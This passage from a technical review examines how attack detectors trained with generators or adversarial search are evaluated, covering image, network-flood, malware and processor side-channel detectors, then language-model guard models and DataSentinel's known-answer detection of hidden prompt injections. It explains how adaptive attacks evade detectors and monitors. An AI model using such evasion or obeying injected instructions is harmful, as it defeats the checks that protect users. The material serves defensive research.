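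The threshold depends only on benign data because developers have no examples of a new family when they set it. The number of benign inputs limits the threshold's precision. With 10,000 benign inputs, the threshold for a 1% false positive rate is the score that 100 of them exceed. That count would vary by about 10 from one sample to the next, so the true rate is probably between 0.8% and 1.2%.

### Training on many attacks is not transfer

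*NeuroTrace* separates several tests that are easy to confuse. Its detector uses a graph of which parts of an image classifier activate as the classifier processes an image. The experiments on CIFAR-10 used six attacks, three white-box and three black-box.

| Training attacks | Test attacks | Detection rate at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| One | New samples of the same one | 89–99% |
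| All six | Each of the six | 100% |
| Three white-box | Three black-box | 93–100% |
| Three black-box | Three white-box | 97–100% |

Only the last two rows test transfer, because the other detectors had trained on the attacks they faced. The transfer results look excellent, but the test sets were small. All the percentages except those that depend on the number of alarms are multiples of 1/30 or 1/60, which suggests about 30 attacks and 30 benign images per test. With 30 benign images, one false alarm is a rate of 3.3%, so a "1%" rate means there were no false alarms, which is compatible with a true rate of nearly 10%.

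All six attacks also had the same limit on changes to each pixel, about 77 on the 0–255 scale, so this is transfer to a new search method, not to a new kind of change.

For both malware attacks, *NeuroTrace* reports an AUROC of 100% and a detection rate of 0% at a 1% false positive rate. These figures can't both be right, because an AUROC of 100% means that some threshold catches every attack without a false alarm. The paper attributes the zeros to a degenerate curve. Developers can avoid this software problem by fixing a threshold first and then counting the attacks that score above it.

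### What 19 families can show

Suppose a detector catches 16 of 19 held-out attack families, a success rate of 84%. Catching a family means flagging at least 90% of its samples at a 1% false positive rate. Developers should choose this definition before the test.

What they want to know is how likely the detector is to catch the next family. If the 19 families are like independent draws from the families it will meet, the number caught follows a binomial distribution. The exact 95% interval runs from $p_L$, the rate at which 16 or more successes would occur only 2.5% of the time, to $p_U$, the rate at which 16 or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time:

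$$\sum_{k=16}^{19}\binom{19}{k}p_L^k(1-p_L)^{19-k}=0.025,\qquad \sum_{k=0}^{16}\binom{19}{k}p_U^k(1-p_U)^{19-k}=0.025$$

The solutions are 0.604 and 0.966, so the interval is roughly 60% to 97%.

Collecting more samples of each family doesn't narrow the interval, because there are still only 19 families. Even a million samples per family would only confirm which 16 the detector catches. Catching 84 of 100 families would narrow the interval to about 75% to 91%. If many of the families are closely related, the real uncertainty is larger than the formula gives.

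The same limit affects comparisons. Suppose the detector trained with a generator catches 16 families, and the control detector from step 4 catches 13 of those 16 and no others. If the generator made no difference, each of the three families caught by only one detector would be equally likely to be caught by either, and the same detector would catch all three a quarter of the time. If the control again caught nothing that the other detector missed, the detector trained with the generator would need to catch six families that the control missed for the difference to be significant at the usual 5% level.

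### What a 1% false positive rate costs

Suppose a detector catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of benign inputs, and one input in 10,000 is an attack. A million inputs then contain 100 attacks and 999,900 benign inputs. The detector flags 95 of the attacks and 9,999 of the benign inputs, so the share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{95}{95+9{,}999}\approx 0.94\%$$

An analyst would check about 106 alarms for each attack found. Catching all 100 attacks would raise the share of alarms that are real attacks to only 0.99%. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.01% instead would raise that share to 49%.

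For attacks this rare, a generator makes the detector worse if it adds 5 percentage points to the detection rate but doubles the false alarms. Measuring a false alarm rate as low as 0.01% also requires a lot of benign test data. If a detector raises no false alarms on 30,000 benign inputs, developers can be about 95% confident that its false alarm rate is below 0.01%. With only 1,000 inputs, they would learn almost nothing about whether the rate is that low.

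### Denial-of-service traffic and a control without a GAN

In *GADoT*, Abdelaty, Scott-Hayward and colleagues (2022) tested GAN-based training on two kinds of denial-of-service flood. A SYN flood sends a server many requests to open a connection, and an HTTP flood sends it many requests for web pages. Their detector, LUCID, is a convolutional network that receives 11 features for each of up to ten packets in a flow.

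Abdelaty and colleagues trained a GAN (WGAN-GP) on benign traffic only. They then copied the recorded attacks and replaced one feature at a time with values from the GAN's output, or filled the unused packet slots with generated packets. They trained the detector on benign traffic, the recorded attacks and the altered copies. They deliberately gave the GAN no feedback from the detector, arguing that a detector involved in producing its own training attacks may learn to make those attacks weak instead of learning to resist strong ones.

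One control in the experiment closely matches the control in step 4. It follows the same procedure and makes the same number of altered attacks, but takes the replacement values from real benign traffic. A second control uses the fast gradient sign method. The table gives detection rates calculated from the published miss rates.

| Change to the flood | Before | With GAN values | With real benign values | With fast gradient attacks |
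|---|---|---|---|---|
| SYN: IP flags | 49.3% | 100.0% | 49.3% | 49.3% |
| SYN: packet length | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| SYN: repeated packets | 91.5% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| SYN: dummy packets | 65.1% | 100.0% | 96.2% | 85.1% |
| SYN: flags, length, repeated packets | 46.3% | 99.6% | 98.7% | 84.0% |
| SYN: flags, length, dummy packets | 41.6% | 100.0% | 95.7% | 43.4% |
| HTTP: delays | 38.5% | 98.2% | 83.4% | 68.8% |
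| HTTP: split packets | 89.8% | 100.0% | 98.9% | 79.8% |

Abdelaty and colleagues made the test attacks by altering real packets with a packet-editing tool, so an attacker could make every change. Two of the tests combined three changes, while each training copy had only one.

Most of the improvement was possible without a GAN, since real benign values did nearly as well in most rows. The GAN was clearly better only for IP flags and HTTP delays. Abdelaty and colleagues suggest that real values failed on the flags because the benign traffic didn't contain the altered setting.

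The detectors also had different false positive rates. The published scores don't give these directly, but if the test set had equal numbers of attacks and benign flows, as the SYN training set did, the scores imply the following rates on SYN traffic:

| Training | False positive rate on SYN traffic |
|---|---|
| Before | 0.2% |
| With real benign values | 0.9% |
| With fast gradient attacks | 1.3% |
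| With GAN values | 2.7% |

The GAN version therefore raised about three times as many false alarms as the version with real values. Some of its advantage on SYN floods may come from flagging more traffic overall. If one flow in 10,000 were an attack, the share of alarms on unaltered traffic that were real attacks would fall from about 6% before GAN training to 0.4% after. Attack flows are far more common during a flood, but most networks are not under attack most of the time.

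Invalid attacks in the training data may explain part of the increase. The procedure replaced all 11 features in turn, including the flags that mark a packet as a request to open a connection. Without those flags, the traffic is no longer a SYN flood, but the detector still learned to classify it as an attack.

On HTTP traffic, the false positive rate was about 1% with either GAN values or real ones. The improvement from 83.4% to 98.2% on delayed floods is therefore the best evidence here that the GAN helped.

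Abdelaty and colleagues held out no attack family from training. All eight tests used new variants of floods that were in the training data, and nobody optimised an attack against the retrained detector. They conclude that their training set covers the space of changes attackers might exploit, but testing eight changes fixed in advance can't establish that.

### Training the attacker again

Hu and Tan (2017) carried out the missing step for malware in *Generating Adversarial Malware Examples for Black-Box Attacks Based on GAN*. Their generator, MalGAN, adds system functions to the list of those a malicious program calls. It has no access to the internals of the detector it attacks, so it learns from a substitute network that imitates the detector's decisions.

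Hu and Tan retrained the detector on MalGAN examples that had got past it, and it learned to catch them. But when they then retrained MalGAN against the updated detector, the new examples got past it too. Retraining had protected the detector against one fixed generator, but not against an attacker who could repeat the process.

This was a single round of retraining, whereas alternating updates repeat the exchange many times. But more rounds may not change the result. Even after long alternating training, Wang and Yu's classifier lost much of its accuracy against a newly trained generator.

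The new attacker in step 5 should start from fresh random weights and train for longer than the generator did. Ideally, developers train several attackers, at least one with a different architecture, and include an attack that doesn't use the detector's gradients. An attack counts as a success only if it still works and its score stays below the fixed threshold. Developers should apply the attackers to both known and held-out families and report the result for the best attacker. If they retrain the detector on what an attacker found, they need a new attacker for the next test.

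### Attacks that target the detector itself

Some detectors protect a separate classifier by looking for altered images. An ordinary attack on the classifier is a weak test of such a detector because the attack is not designed to evade the detector. In *Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure*, Lapid, Dubin and Sipper (2024) show how misleading that test can be. They trained 18 detectors to recognise images altered by PGD, using six network architectures on each of three image sets. All 18 had an AUROC of 1.00 against PGD.

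The next tests used two versions of PGD that attack the classifier and the detector together. Selective PGD aims each step at whichever of the two it has not yet fooled. Orthogonal PGD also removes the part of each step that would interfere with the other goal. For example, if the detector's gradient is (1, 1) and the classifier's is (1, 0), the step against the detector becomes (0, 1), which leaves the classifier's loss roughly unchanged.

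Under orthogonal PGD, 15 of the 18 detectors had an AUROC that rounds to 0. These detectors scored the altered images as more benign than real benign images. At a 5% false positive rate, between 84% and 98% of attacks succeeded, depending on the image set.

Lapid and colleagues next trained the detectors, without changing the classifier, on images altered by orthogonal PGD. They computed new attacks against the current detector for every batch. After this training, the lowest AUROC under either attack was 0.94, and no more than 6% of attacks succeeded against any detector.

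This is a large improvement, and the test attacks were optimised against the finished detectors. But one of the two attacks was the one used in training, and the other is closely related to it. Both could change each pixel by up to 16 on the 0–255 scale, the same limit as in training. Smaller changes were harder to detect, and attack success rates reached 17% against some detectors.

The results are surprisingly good, given that PGD-trained classifiers in Wang and Yu's tests misclassified many images under changes half as large, and that earlier theoretical work suggests detecting altered images can be nearly as hard as classifying them correctly. After retraining, the attacks stopped making progress within a few steps. Lapid and colleagues interpret this as a sign of robustness, but vanishing gradients can also stall an attack. Attacks that need no gradients would help distinguish these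 explanations.

Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) report much weaker protection in *Learning to Verify*. They keep the classifier fixed and train a second network, the verifier, on images that PGD has altered to fool both networks. The verifier learns to recover each image's original class. The system rejects a new image if the verifier's probability for the class that the classifier chose is below a threshold. Each class has its own threshold, set to reject 5% of clean images in a separate calibration set.

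They then attacked the classifier and verifier together in several ways. APGD was not used in training, but like the training attack, it can change each pixel by at most 8 on the 0–255 scale. The last attack instead limits the sum of the squared pixel changes. Each cell gives the detection rate at a 1% false positive rate, then at 5%.

| Images | PGD (used in training) | APGD | Limit on total size |
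|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 21.5%, 38.8% | 21.5%, 38.6% | 1.4%, 2.7% |
| SVHN | 24.8%, 41.7% | 24.8%, 42.1% | 1.6%, 2.4% |
| STL-10 | 29.0%, 46.9% | 29.4%, 47.0% | 47.2%, 62.0% |

The results for PGD and APGD are almost identical, so the new algorithm added little to the test. Changing the limit was a much harder test on two of the image sets, where about 95% of attacks passed the calibrated thresholds.

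Image size may explain why STL-10 was different. With values scaled from 0 to 1, changing every value in a 32-pixel-wide CIFAR-10 or SVHN image by the maximum amount allowed in training gives a total distance of about 1.7. The same change gives about 5.2 in a 96-pixel-wide image, the usual size for STL-10. The total limit of 3.0 in the last column was therefore larger than anything in training for CIFAR-10 and SVHN, but not for STL-10.

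When Vashagh and Razavi-Far attacked four older detection methods, each through its own score, at least 97% of PGD attacks got past them, compared with 51% to 57% for the verifier. Training on attacks against the verifier accounts for nearly all of that difference. Without that training, the verifier's AUROC on CIFAR-10 fell from 0.817 to 0.010, and 99.8% of attacks got past it.

A further refinement made the training attacks imitate the classifier's internal activity for the target class. Removing it raised the detection AUROC on CIFAR-10 from 0.791 to 0.832 but lowered the verifier's accuracy on clean images.

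Lapid's and Vashagh's results are hard to compare directly because the detectors, the size of the changes and the attackers' goals all differ. Both sets of results support training a detector on attacks that target it. Both studies used gradient attacks such as PGD instead of a generator, and neither tested an unrelated family of attacks.

### How often studies run these tests

*Adversarial Defense in Cybersecurity* gives no separate count of studies that test held-out families or adaptive attackers. It sorts its 289 publications by their strongest form of evidence:

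| Strongest evidence | Publications |
|---|---|
| Ordinary offline tests | 146 (51%) |
| Tests on other datasets, later periods, unseen classes or adversarial attacks | 108 (37%) |
| Tests aimed at deployment, such as on a testbed or with measured resource use | 35 (12%) |
| Sustained use in a real system | 0 |

About half of the publications therefore had neither kind of test. Not all of the 37% in the second group tested new attack families, because that group also includes several weaker tests, such as running a detector on another dataset that contains the same attacks. Only 10 publications focused mainly on unknown threats or changing attacks.

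The other steps of the procedure are also uncommon. Among the 231 publications with original experiments, 207 compared their method with another, but only 31 removed or replaced components to see which ones mattered. A false positive rate was reported in 64, and repeated runs in 16. The review found 150 pairs of results that might be comparable across studies, but none matched in both data split and preprocessing.

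These counts may not represent the whole field, since the reviewers could not obtain 410 of the 718 reports they sought from databases. The counts also depend on what each publication reported, and some teams may have run tests without mentioning them.

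## A worked case: detecting processor attacks

A microarchitectural attack reads or corrupts another program's data by exploiting the shortcuts a processor takes to run faster, such as guessing which instructions will come next. The processor's hardware counters track the number of cache misses, wrong guesses, cancelled instructions and similar events.

*EVAX* (Mirbagher Ajorpaz, Moghimi and colleagues, 2022) uses a GAN to train a detector that takes these counters as its input. It uses the augmentation arrangement, in which a separate detector trains on the generator's output. The aim was to reduce the performance overhead of existing defences. One defence, fencing, stops the processor from running ahead at every branch, and it had an overhead of 74% in the paper's simulations. A detector that switched fencing on only when a program looked suspicious would avoid most of that overhead, but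 it would have to detect an attack before any data leaked.

### PerSpectron, the baseline

EVAX extends the detector introduced in *PerSpectron* (Mirbagher-Ajorpaz, Pokam and colleagues, 2020). This detector is a perceptron, a single layer of weights small enough to fit into a processor. It converts each counter to 1 if its value is above half its recorded maximum, and to 0 otherwise. It then adds up the weights of the counters that are 1 and flags the program if the total passes a threshold.

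A processor simulator supplied 1,159 counters. The team chose 106 that correlated strongly with known attacks. They kept similar counters from different parts of the processor so that an attack that left no trace in one part might still show up in another.

In tests that left several attacks out of training at a time, PerSpectron had a mean accuracy of 99.79%. It caught 94% of samples of CacheOut, an attack disclosed after PerSpectron was developed, and 91% of samples of SpectreV2, which the team kept out of training throughout. In the one class split that the team published, about 23% of test samples were attacks, so with an overall error of 0.21%, PerSpectron could have missed at most 0.9% of them. CacheOut and SpectreV2 must therefore have made up only a small part of the test set, so their lower detection rates had little effect on the mean.

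### The game and the separate detector

EVAX sets a deep generator against a single-layer discriminator of the same design as PerSpectron. One round of training runs as follows.

1. Draw a recorded sample of 145 counter values, with a label that names the type of attack or marks the sample as benign.
2. Give the generator random noise and a label, and let it produce 145 counter values.
3. Update the discriminator to output 1 for a recorded sample with the right label, and 0 for a generated sample or a wrong label.
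4. Update the generator to increase the discriminator's error.

For each test on a held-out attack, the trained generator produced about 257,000 attack samples and 70,000 benign ones. The team added these to the recorded data and retrained the detector.

Mirbagher Ajorpaz and colleagues warn against using the discriminator as the detector, because it learns to tell recorded samples from generated ones, not suspicious programs from safe ones. A recorded attack and a recorded benign program should both get a 1, so no threshold on this output separates them. Their pseudocode confuses this point by calculating the discriminator's error against a malicious-or-safe target, so anyone rebuilding the system should follow the written description.

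They also describe the generated attacks as very hard to distinguish from benign programs, but the game, as they describe it, doesn't reward that resemblance. The generator succeeds by imitating recorded samples with the same label, and it gets no information about which attacks the detector misses.

### What the correlation score adds

A single-layer discriminator can check very little about a sample. Suppose it outputs $D(x)=\sigma(w\cdot x+b)$, where $\sigma$ turns a score into a probability. At $w=0$ and $b=0$ it outputs 1/2 for everything, and the gradient of the original GAN objective with respect to $w$ is

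$$\tfrac12\big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{recorded}}[x]-\mathbb{E}_{\text{generated}}[x]\big)$$

If every counter has the same average in both groups, this gradient and the gradient with respect to $b$ are both zero. The objective is concave in $w$ and $b$, so the generator only has to match the averages to make a constant output of 1/2 optimal for the discriminator.

For example, a recorded attack might have two counters and four samples, with both counters at 1 in two samples and both at 0 in the other two. In the generated version, the counters alternate, so exactly one is 1 in each sample. Each counter is 1 half of the time in both versions, so the discriminator can't tell them apart, even though the generated version lacks the pattern that marks the attack.

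The team's similarity score detects this kind of difference. It uses a Gram matrix, whose entry for counters $i$ and $j$ is the sum of their products over all the samples. For the recorded attack above, all four entries are 2. For the generated version, the entries on the diagonal are 2 and the others are 0. The score compares the two matrices:

$$L_{GM}=\frac{1}{4\alpha N^2}\sum_{i,j}\big(GM^{\text{recorded}}_{ij}-GM^{\text{generated}}_{ij}\big)^2$$

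$N$ is the number of counters and $\alpha$ is a constant. In the example the sum is 8, so the score is $8/(16\alpha)=0.5/\alpha$. The team began collecting samples once the score fell to about 0.1. They don't report $\alpha$, so other developers can't reuse that threshold.

The team uses the score to decide when to start collecting samples, but not to train the generator. The score ignores order, because a sum of products stays the same when the samples are rearranged. For example, the cache attack Flush+Reload removes data from the cache, then times how long the data takes to load again. A record with these steps reversed would get the same score, even though the attack would fail. The team also checked one generated example of each attack type by eye.

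### Twelve new counters

EVAX also uses 133 existing counters, 27 more than PerSpectron, and adds 12 new ones that combine existing counters with a logical AND. One of the new counters is active only when the processor is both cancelling instructions and reading data from its queue of pending writes. There are about 259 million possible combinations of three counters, so instead of testing them all, the team took combinations from the strongest connections inside the trained generator.

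A combined counter lets a single layer learn rules that it could not learn before. In the two-counter example, the attack is present when both counters are 1 or both are 0. No weighted sum of the two counters can express that rule. If we add a third input that is 1 only when both counters are 1, and give the three inputs weights of −1, −1 and 2, the total is 0 for the attack and −1 otherwise. The new counters could therefore improve the detector without any generated samples.

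### Results on altered and held-out attacks

The largest test used 1.2 million samples from three attack-generation tools, Transynther, TRRespass and Osiris. PerSpectron had an AUROC of 0.797 and EVAX 0.985. Neither detector had trained on the tools' output, but both had trained on two-thirds of the recorded attack samples. The recorded attacks included several from the work behind these tools, so the result is mainly evidence about detecting new variants of known attacks.

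The second test used 19 attack types, counting three versions of Medusa as one, and held out one type at a time. The table shows the results the team describes individually.

| Held-out attack | How it works | PerSpectron | EVAX | EVAX once trained on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRAMA | Leaks data through shared memory buffers | Missed | 99% | – |
| Medusa | Leaks data in the style of Meltdown, an earlier attack | 38% | 98% | – |
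| FlushConflict | Finds where the operating system's core sits in memory | 63% | 97% | – |
| RDRAND channel | Sends data covertly through the random-number instruction | – | 95% | – |
| SMotherSpectre | Times competition for the processor's execution ports | – | Missed | 99.7% |
| MicroScope | Makes the victim repeat the same instructions | – | Missed | 99.3% |
| Leaky Buddies | Passes data between the processor and its graphics unit | – | Missed | 99.0% |

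If EVAX caught the other 12 types, it caught 16 of 19, which is consistent with a true detection rate between 60% and 97%. The types are also related. For example, Meltdown stayed in the training data when Medusa was held out, and Rowhammer, which also attacks memory chips, stayed in when DRAMA was held out. The three missed attacks seem to use mechanisms that none of the other types closely share.

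Those three misses are the most informative result on whether a generator can anticipate new attacks. Once the team added recorded samples of these attacks to the training data, the detector caught at least 99% of them, so the 145 counters contained enough information to recognise all three. The detector had missed them because it lacked suitable training examples, which a generator trained on the other attacks did not supply.

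Each percentage is the share of an attack's samples that the detector flagged, whereas a miss means that data leaked before the first alarm. A detector could flag 98% of the samples and still be too late if the other 2% came at the start. The team also doesn't state the false positive rate for each percentage.

### False alarms

The team trained the full system on every attack type and made the detector sensitive enough to stop all of them before they leaked data. EVAX then raised 3.4 false alarms per million instructions, compared with 27 for PerSpectron. The simulated processor runs at 2 GHz and usually completed more than 0.85 instructions per cycle, so EVAX would raise over 5,000 false alarms a second. No human could check that many, but here an alarm only switches the processor to a slower mode.

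The overhead of fencing fell from 74% to 3.46%, and that of InvisiSpec, a defence that hides the traces of speculative work, fell from 27% to 1.26%. Both new figures are about 4.7% of the original overhead, which suggests that the defence was on for roughly that share of the time. This is hard to reconcile with the team's statement that each alarm kept the defence on for a million instructions. With 3.4 evenly spread alarms per million instructions, a new alarm would come before each period ended, so the defence would never switch off. Either the false alarms were concentrated in a small part of the code, or the defence stayed on for a shorter period. The team also tried periods of 10,000 instructions, which would keep the defence on for 3.4% of the time.

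### Whether held-out attacks influenced the counters

In each held-out test, Mirbagher Ajorpaz and colleagues removed the attack before training the GAN and the detector, but they kept the same 145 counters. They don't say which attacks they used when choosing those counters. If they used all 19, they chose the detector's inputs partly by using the attacks they later held out, as with the count of failed logins in the password-guessing example.

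PerSpectron has a similar problem, and the evidence for it is clearer. Mirbagher-Ajorpaz and colleagues list the attacks whose correlations they used to choose the 106 counters, and these include most of the attacks they later held out in turn. The list excludes CacheOut and SpectreV2, so the 94% and 91% figures are more trustworthy than the overall accuracy.

A leak of this kind would not guarantee detection, since EVAX missed three attacks that may also have influenced the choice of counters. But it could have raised the rates for Medusa and FlushConflict, though the published results don't show by how much. Choosing the counters again for each held-out attack would have added little work, because the team already trained a new GAN each time and could have taken the 12 combined counters from it.

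### How much of the improvement the generator explains

EVAX differs from PerSpectron in both its counters and its training samples. Separating the two effects requires changing one at a time:

| Counters | Extra training samples | Published result |
|---|---|---|
| PerSpectron's 106 | None | AUROC of 0.797 on the tools' attacks |
| PerSpectron's 106 | From attack-generation tools | Mean error on held-out attacks about ten times that of EVAX |
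| PerSpectron's 106 | From the generator | Not reported |
| EVAX's 145 | None | Not reported |
| EVAX's 145 | From the generator | AUROC of 0.985 on the tools' attacks |

The second row is a valuable control if the retrained PerSpectron kept its original counters, which the team implies but does not state. In that case, it shows that adding attack samples from another source was not enough to match EVAX, but not whether the new counters or the generated samples explain EVAX's better results.

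The team also reports that, on attacks that evade PerSpectron, retraining on the tools' output raised accuracy to at most 78%, while EVAX reached 93%. Choosing test attacks because the baseline misses them favours any new detector, so this gap probably overstates EVAX's advantage.

An experiment with deeper networks comes closest to isolating the generator's effect. With ordinary training, a 16-layer network had an accuracy of 57–90%, depending on the workload. With EVAX's training, its accuracy was 95–99%, and a single-layer network reached 88–99%. If the ordinarily trained networks also received all 145 counters, the generated samples account for most of the improvement, but the team does not say which counters those networks received.

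They attribute this result mainly to the generator producing cleaner samples, rather than new attacks. Recorded samples contain noise, for instance from calls to the operating system in the middle of an attack. If this explanation is right, cleaning the recorded data might achieve much of the same improvement without a GAN.

They also give a more specific account of how generated samples helped. One counter records stalls at the start of the processor's pipeline, which can come from flushes, cache misses or traps (interruptions caused by errors). They say PerSpectron had learned to connect these stalls with flushes and cache misses but not with traps. As EVAX trained on generated benign samples, a weight that had been near 0 rose to 2, and they credit this change with the better detection of attacks that exploit errors. This account covers only one weight in one detector, and 2 is outside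 the range of −2 to 1 that they give for the weights elsewhere.

### The simulator and the missing attacks

All of these results come from gem5, a program that simulates a processor, in this case with one core running one thread. The simulator does not model Rowhammer, so the team wrote a module that flips bits in memory after enough repeated accesses. They simulated only the processor's side of Leaky Buddies. Mirbagher-Ajorpaz and colleagues had noted that some attack variations leak no data in the simulator. An alarm on one of these variations shows that the detector recognises suspicious activity, not that it prevented a leak. The detector also can't run as designed on existing chips, because software on Intel processors can monitor only four counters at a time and the 12 combined counters would need new circuits.

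The benign programs came from SPEC CPU 2006, a collection of benchmarks for tasks such as compression and scheduling. The team ran 30 million instructions from each, about 20 milliseconds at the simulated speed. Web browsers, databases and cloud servers might produce very different false positive rates.

Moving to real hardware would probably require retraining. *Attack Detection with Microarchitectural Traces* (da Silva Barros, 2025) reports over 99% accuracy for a cache-attack detector tested on a single platform, and 98% across platforms after fine-tuning. The cross-platform result is encouraging, but fine-tuning requires data from the new platform.

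The generated samples are lists of counter values, and there is no way to turn them back into programs. Mirbagher Ajorpaz and colleagues regard this as a safety advantage, because attackers can't use the samples. But researchers can't run them as attacks either, which would be the most reliable way to check the generator. A sample could combine a very high number of cancelled loads with almost no loads, which no program could produce, and the detector would still train on it as an attack.

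The EVAX paper's threat model allows an attacker to use any method and to test attacks on a similar detector, but the tests it describes are less demanding. The tools' samples were not tailored to EVAX, and another 29 handmade attacks were designed to evade PerSpectron. The paper states that every attempt to evade EVAX disabled the attack, but it does not describe training a new attacker against the finished detector.

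### Later criticism

EVAX appears to have no published independent replication, but other researchers have tested its baseline, PerSpectron. In *Fast, Robust and Accurate Detection of Cache-based Spectre Attack Phases*, Pashrashid, Hajiabadi and Carlson (2022) rebuilt PerSpectron and attacked it with altered versions of Spectre, which makes the processor run ahead down the wrong branch of a program. PerSpectron's accuracy fell from 99% to 14% when they inserted instructions that do nothing into the phase that trains the processor to mispredict the branch. Inserting slow memory accesses instead reduced it to 55%. Retraining on these attacks did not restore acceptable accuracy.

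The PerSpectron team had also tested slowed-down attacks, and the detector had caught them. But the team added the harmless code before and after the attack's main steps, whereas Pashrashid and colleagues lengthened one of the steps. This small difference in where the attacker could insert code was enough to reverse the result.

Pashrashid and colleagues also assembled a Spectre attack from pieces of a SPEC benchmark, and PerSpectron's accuracy on it was 12%. EVAX's benign training data came from the same benchmark collection, which makes this attack a particular concern for EVAX. A detector that has learned to classify each piece as safe may fail to flag the combination.

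In *SoK*, Kosasih, Feng and colleagues (2024) reached a similar conclusion about counter-based detection of cache attacks in general. They modified a benign program to carry out an attack with no statistically significant change in the counters they monitored. They also found that most of the detectors they reviewed had no public code or data. They don't cite PerSpectron or EVAX, and two of their main objections, slow detection and hidden performance overhead, apply less to a detector built into the processor. Their objection that researchers test against attackers who don't try to hide applies only partly to EVAX, which was tested on disguised attacks but none optimised against the finished detector. Generating more training samples can't help the detector find an attack that leaves all 145 counters within their normal range.

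## Detectors for text and for language-model safety

Generating text blocks the gradient that a GAN's generator learns from. In an image GAN, a small change in the generator's weights makes some pixels slightly brighter or darker, which slightly changes the discriminator's score, so a gradient can pass from the score back to the weights. A language model instead computes a probability for every word in its vocabulary and picks one. A small change in its weights alters the probabilities but usually not the chosen word, so the discriminator's score stays the same and the generator learns nothing.

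### Training without gradients through words

One substitute is reinforcement learning, which treats the detector's score as a reward. Suppose the generator writes text $y$ with probability $p_w(y)$, where $w$ is its weights, and receives a reward $R(y)$ that is higher when the detector thinks the text benign. The gradient of its average reward is

$$\nabla_w \sum_y p_w(y)R(y) = \sum_y R(y)\,\nabla_w p_w(y) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_w}\big[R(y)\,\nabla_w \log p_w(y)\big]$$

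The last step uses $\nabla p = p\,\nabla\log p$. The detector's score is used only as a number, so no gradient has to pass through the words or the detector. The generator writes some texts, collects their scores, and becomes more likely to write the texts with high rewards.

Gradient estimates from sampled text are noisy. Suppose a generator with one weight picks word A or word B, each with probability 1/2, and the probability of A is the logistic function of the weight. The detector gives A an attack probability of 0.9 and B one of 0.3. The generator's reward is one minus that probability, so A earns 0.1 and B earns 0.7. The true gradient of the expected reward is −0.15, which makes A less likely. A single sample of A gives an estimate of 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, which has the wrong sign, and a sample of B gives 0.7 × (−0.5) = −0.35. Subtracting a baseline, here the average reward of 0.4, from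 both rewards turns both estimates into −0.15. Real generators choose among thousands of words hundreds of times in a row, so a good baseline reduces the noise but doesn't remove it.

*RADAR* (Hu, Chen and Ho, 2023), a detector of machine-written text, uses reinforcement learning. *Peer Pressure* (Pahwa, Ge and colleagues, 2026) also uses it, for code reviewers and for guard models, the classifiers that screen a language model's inputs or outputs.

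Another substitute is search, in which a program replaces words one at a time and keeps the replacements that help the attack. The program can use gradients to shortlist candidates, but it still has to try them. *DataSentinel* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2025) uses this kind of search to find hidden instructions that a detector misses.

Developers can also leave the generator's weights fixed and give it a growing pool of attack strategies written in ordinary language. *DARWIN* (Qi, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a guard model this way. *FORK* (Man, Shang and colleagues, 2026) improves the guard through written rules as well.

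Strictly defined, a GAN trains its generator with gradients that pass through the discriminator. None of the five systems above meets this definition, but CAVGAN does because its generator alters a language model's internal activations, which are continuous numbers.

| System | How the attacks improve | Generator's weights change | Detector's weights change |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAVGAN | Gradients from the discriminator | Yes | Yes |
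| RADAR | Reinforcement learning | Yes | Yes |
| Peer Pressure | Reinforcement learning | Yes | Yes |
| DataSentinel | Search over words | No generator network | Yes |
| DARWIN | A growing pool of strategies | No | Yes |
| FORK | Written lessons from earlier attempts | No | No |

Like a GAN, RADAR and Peer Pressure train two networks with opposed goals. DataSentinel is closer to adversarial training with PGD because it runs a new search for attacks against each version of the detector. DARWIN and FORK resemble a GAN only in alternating between attack and defence.

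### Machine-written text

RADAR applies the direct arrangement to text. Its generator is a language model that paraphrases machine-written passages. In each round, the paraphraser rewrites a batch of passages and receives a higher reward when the detector classifies the results as human-written. The detector then trains on human texts, the original machine texts and the paraphrases, with the last two labelled as machine-written.

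Hu, Chen and Ho also tested RADAR on passages paraphrased by GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was not used in its training, and RADAR had a higher AUROC than the other detectors they compared. This is evidence about new variants of a type of attack that RADAR was trained on.

Results on an independent benchmark were less favourable to RADAR. *RAID* (Dugan, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) contains more than six million texts from 11 language models and covers 11 kinds of alteration, including paraphrasing, misspellings and swapped synonyms. At a 5% false positive rate, RADAR caught fewer machine-written texts than Binoculars, a detector that compares the predictions of two ready-made language models and has no adversarial training. So training against a paraphraser did not make RADAR the better detector on this wider range of texts. Both tests used language models from 2023 or earlier, so neither measures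 how well RADAR detects the output of current models.

*Iron Sharpens Iron* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the paraphraser with a generator that finds the words that most affect the detector's decision and substitutes others. The detector, GREATER, trains alongside the generator. The paper reports that fewer attacks succeed against GREATER than against earlier defences, across a range of alterations. These attacks are also altered forms of machine-written text, so the results add to the evidence on variants.

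### Instructions hidden in data

A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in material that a language model processes for a user. For example, a web page might contain a sentence telling any chatbot that summarises the page to recommend a particular site.

DataSentinel builds on known-answer detection, in which a detector gives a language model a secret key, such as seven random letters, and tells it to repeat the key while ignoring the text that follows. If the key is missing from the answer, the model has probably obeyed an instruction hidden in the text, so the detector flags the text. Liu and colleagues train this model to be easier to hijack, because the detector can catch more hidden instructions when the model obeys more of them.

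Let $g$ be the detection model, $k$ the key, and $\ell$ a loss that is small when a model's output matches the desired one. The application's own model is $f$, and $y_e$ is the output the attacker wants from it. Leaving out the fixed instructions given to each model, the objective is

$$\min_g\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{x_c}\big(-\ell(k,g(x_c))-\alpha\,\ell(y_e,f(x_c))\big)\Big]+\beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(k,g(x_t))\big]$$

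where $x_c$ is text with a hidden instruction and $x_t$ is clean text. The inner search wants the detection model to repeat the key and the application's model to obey the attacker. This builds a validity check into the search, since an instruction that hijacks nothing has a high second loss. The outer step trains the detection model to lose the key on $x_c$ and repeat it on $x_t$.

Training runs for three rounds, each with 10 steps of search and then 500 updates of the detection model. To keep the computation manageable, Liu and colleagues let the search change only a short string that joins the clean text to the hidden instruction. The same string has to work for every text in the round, whereas a full search would optimise each text separately. This restriction weakens the coverage bound.

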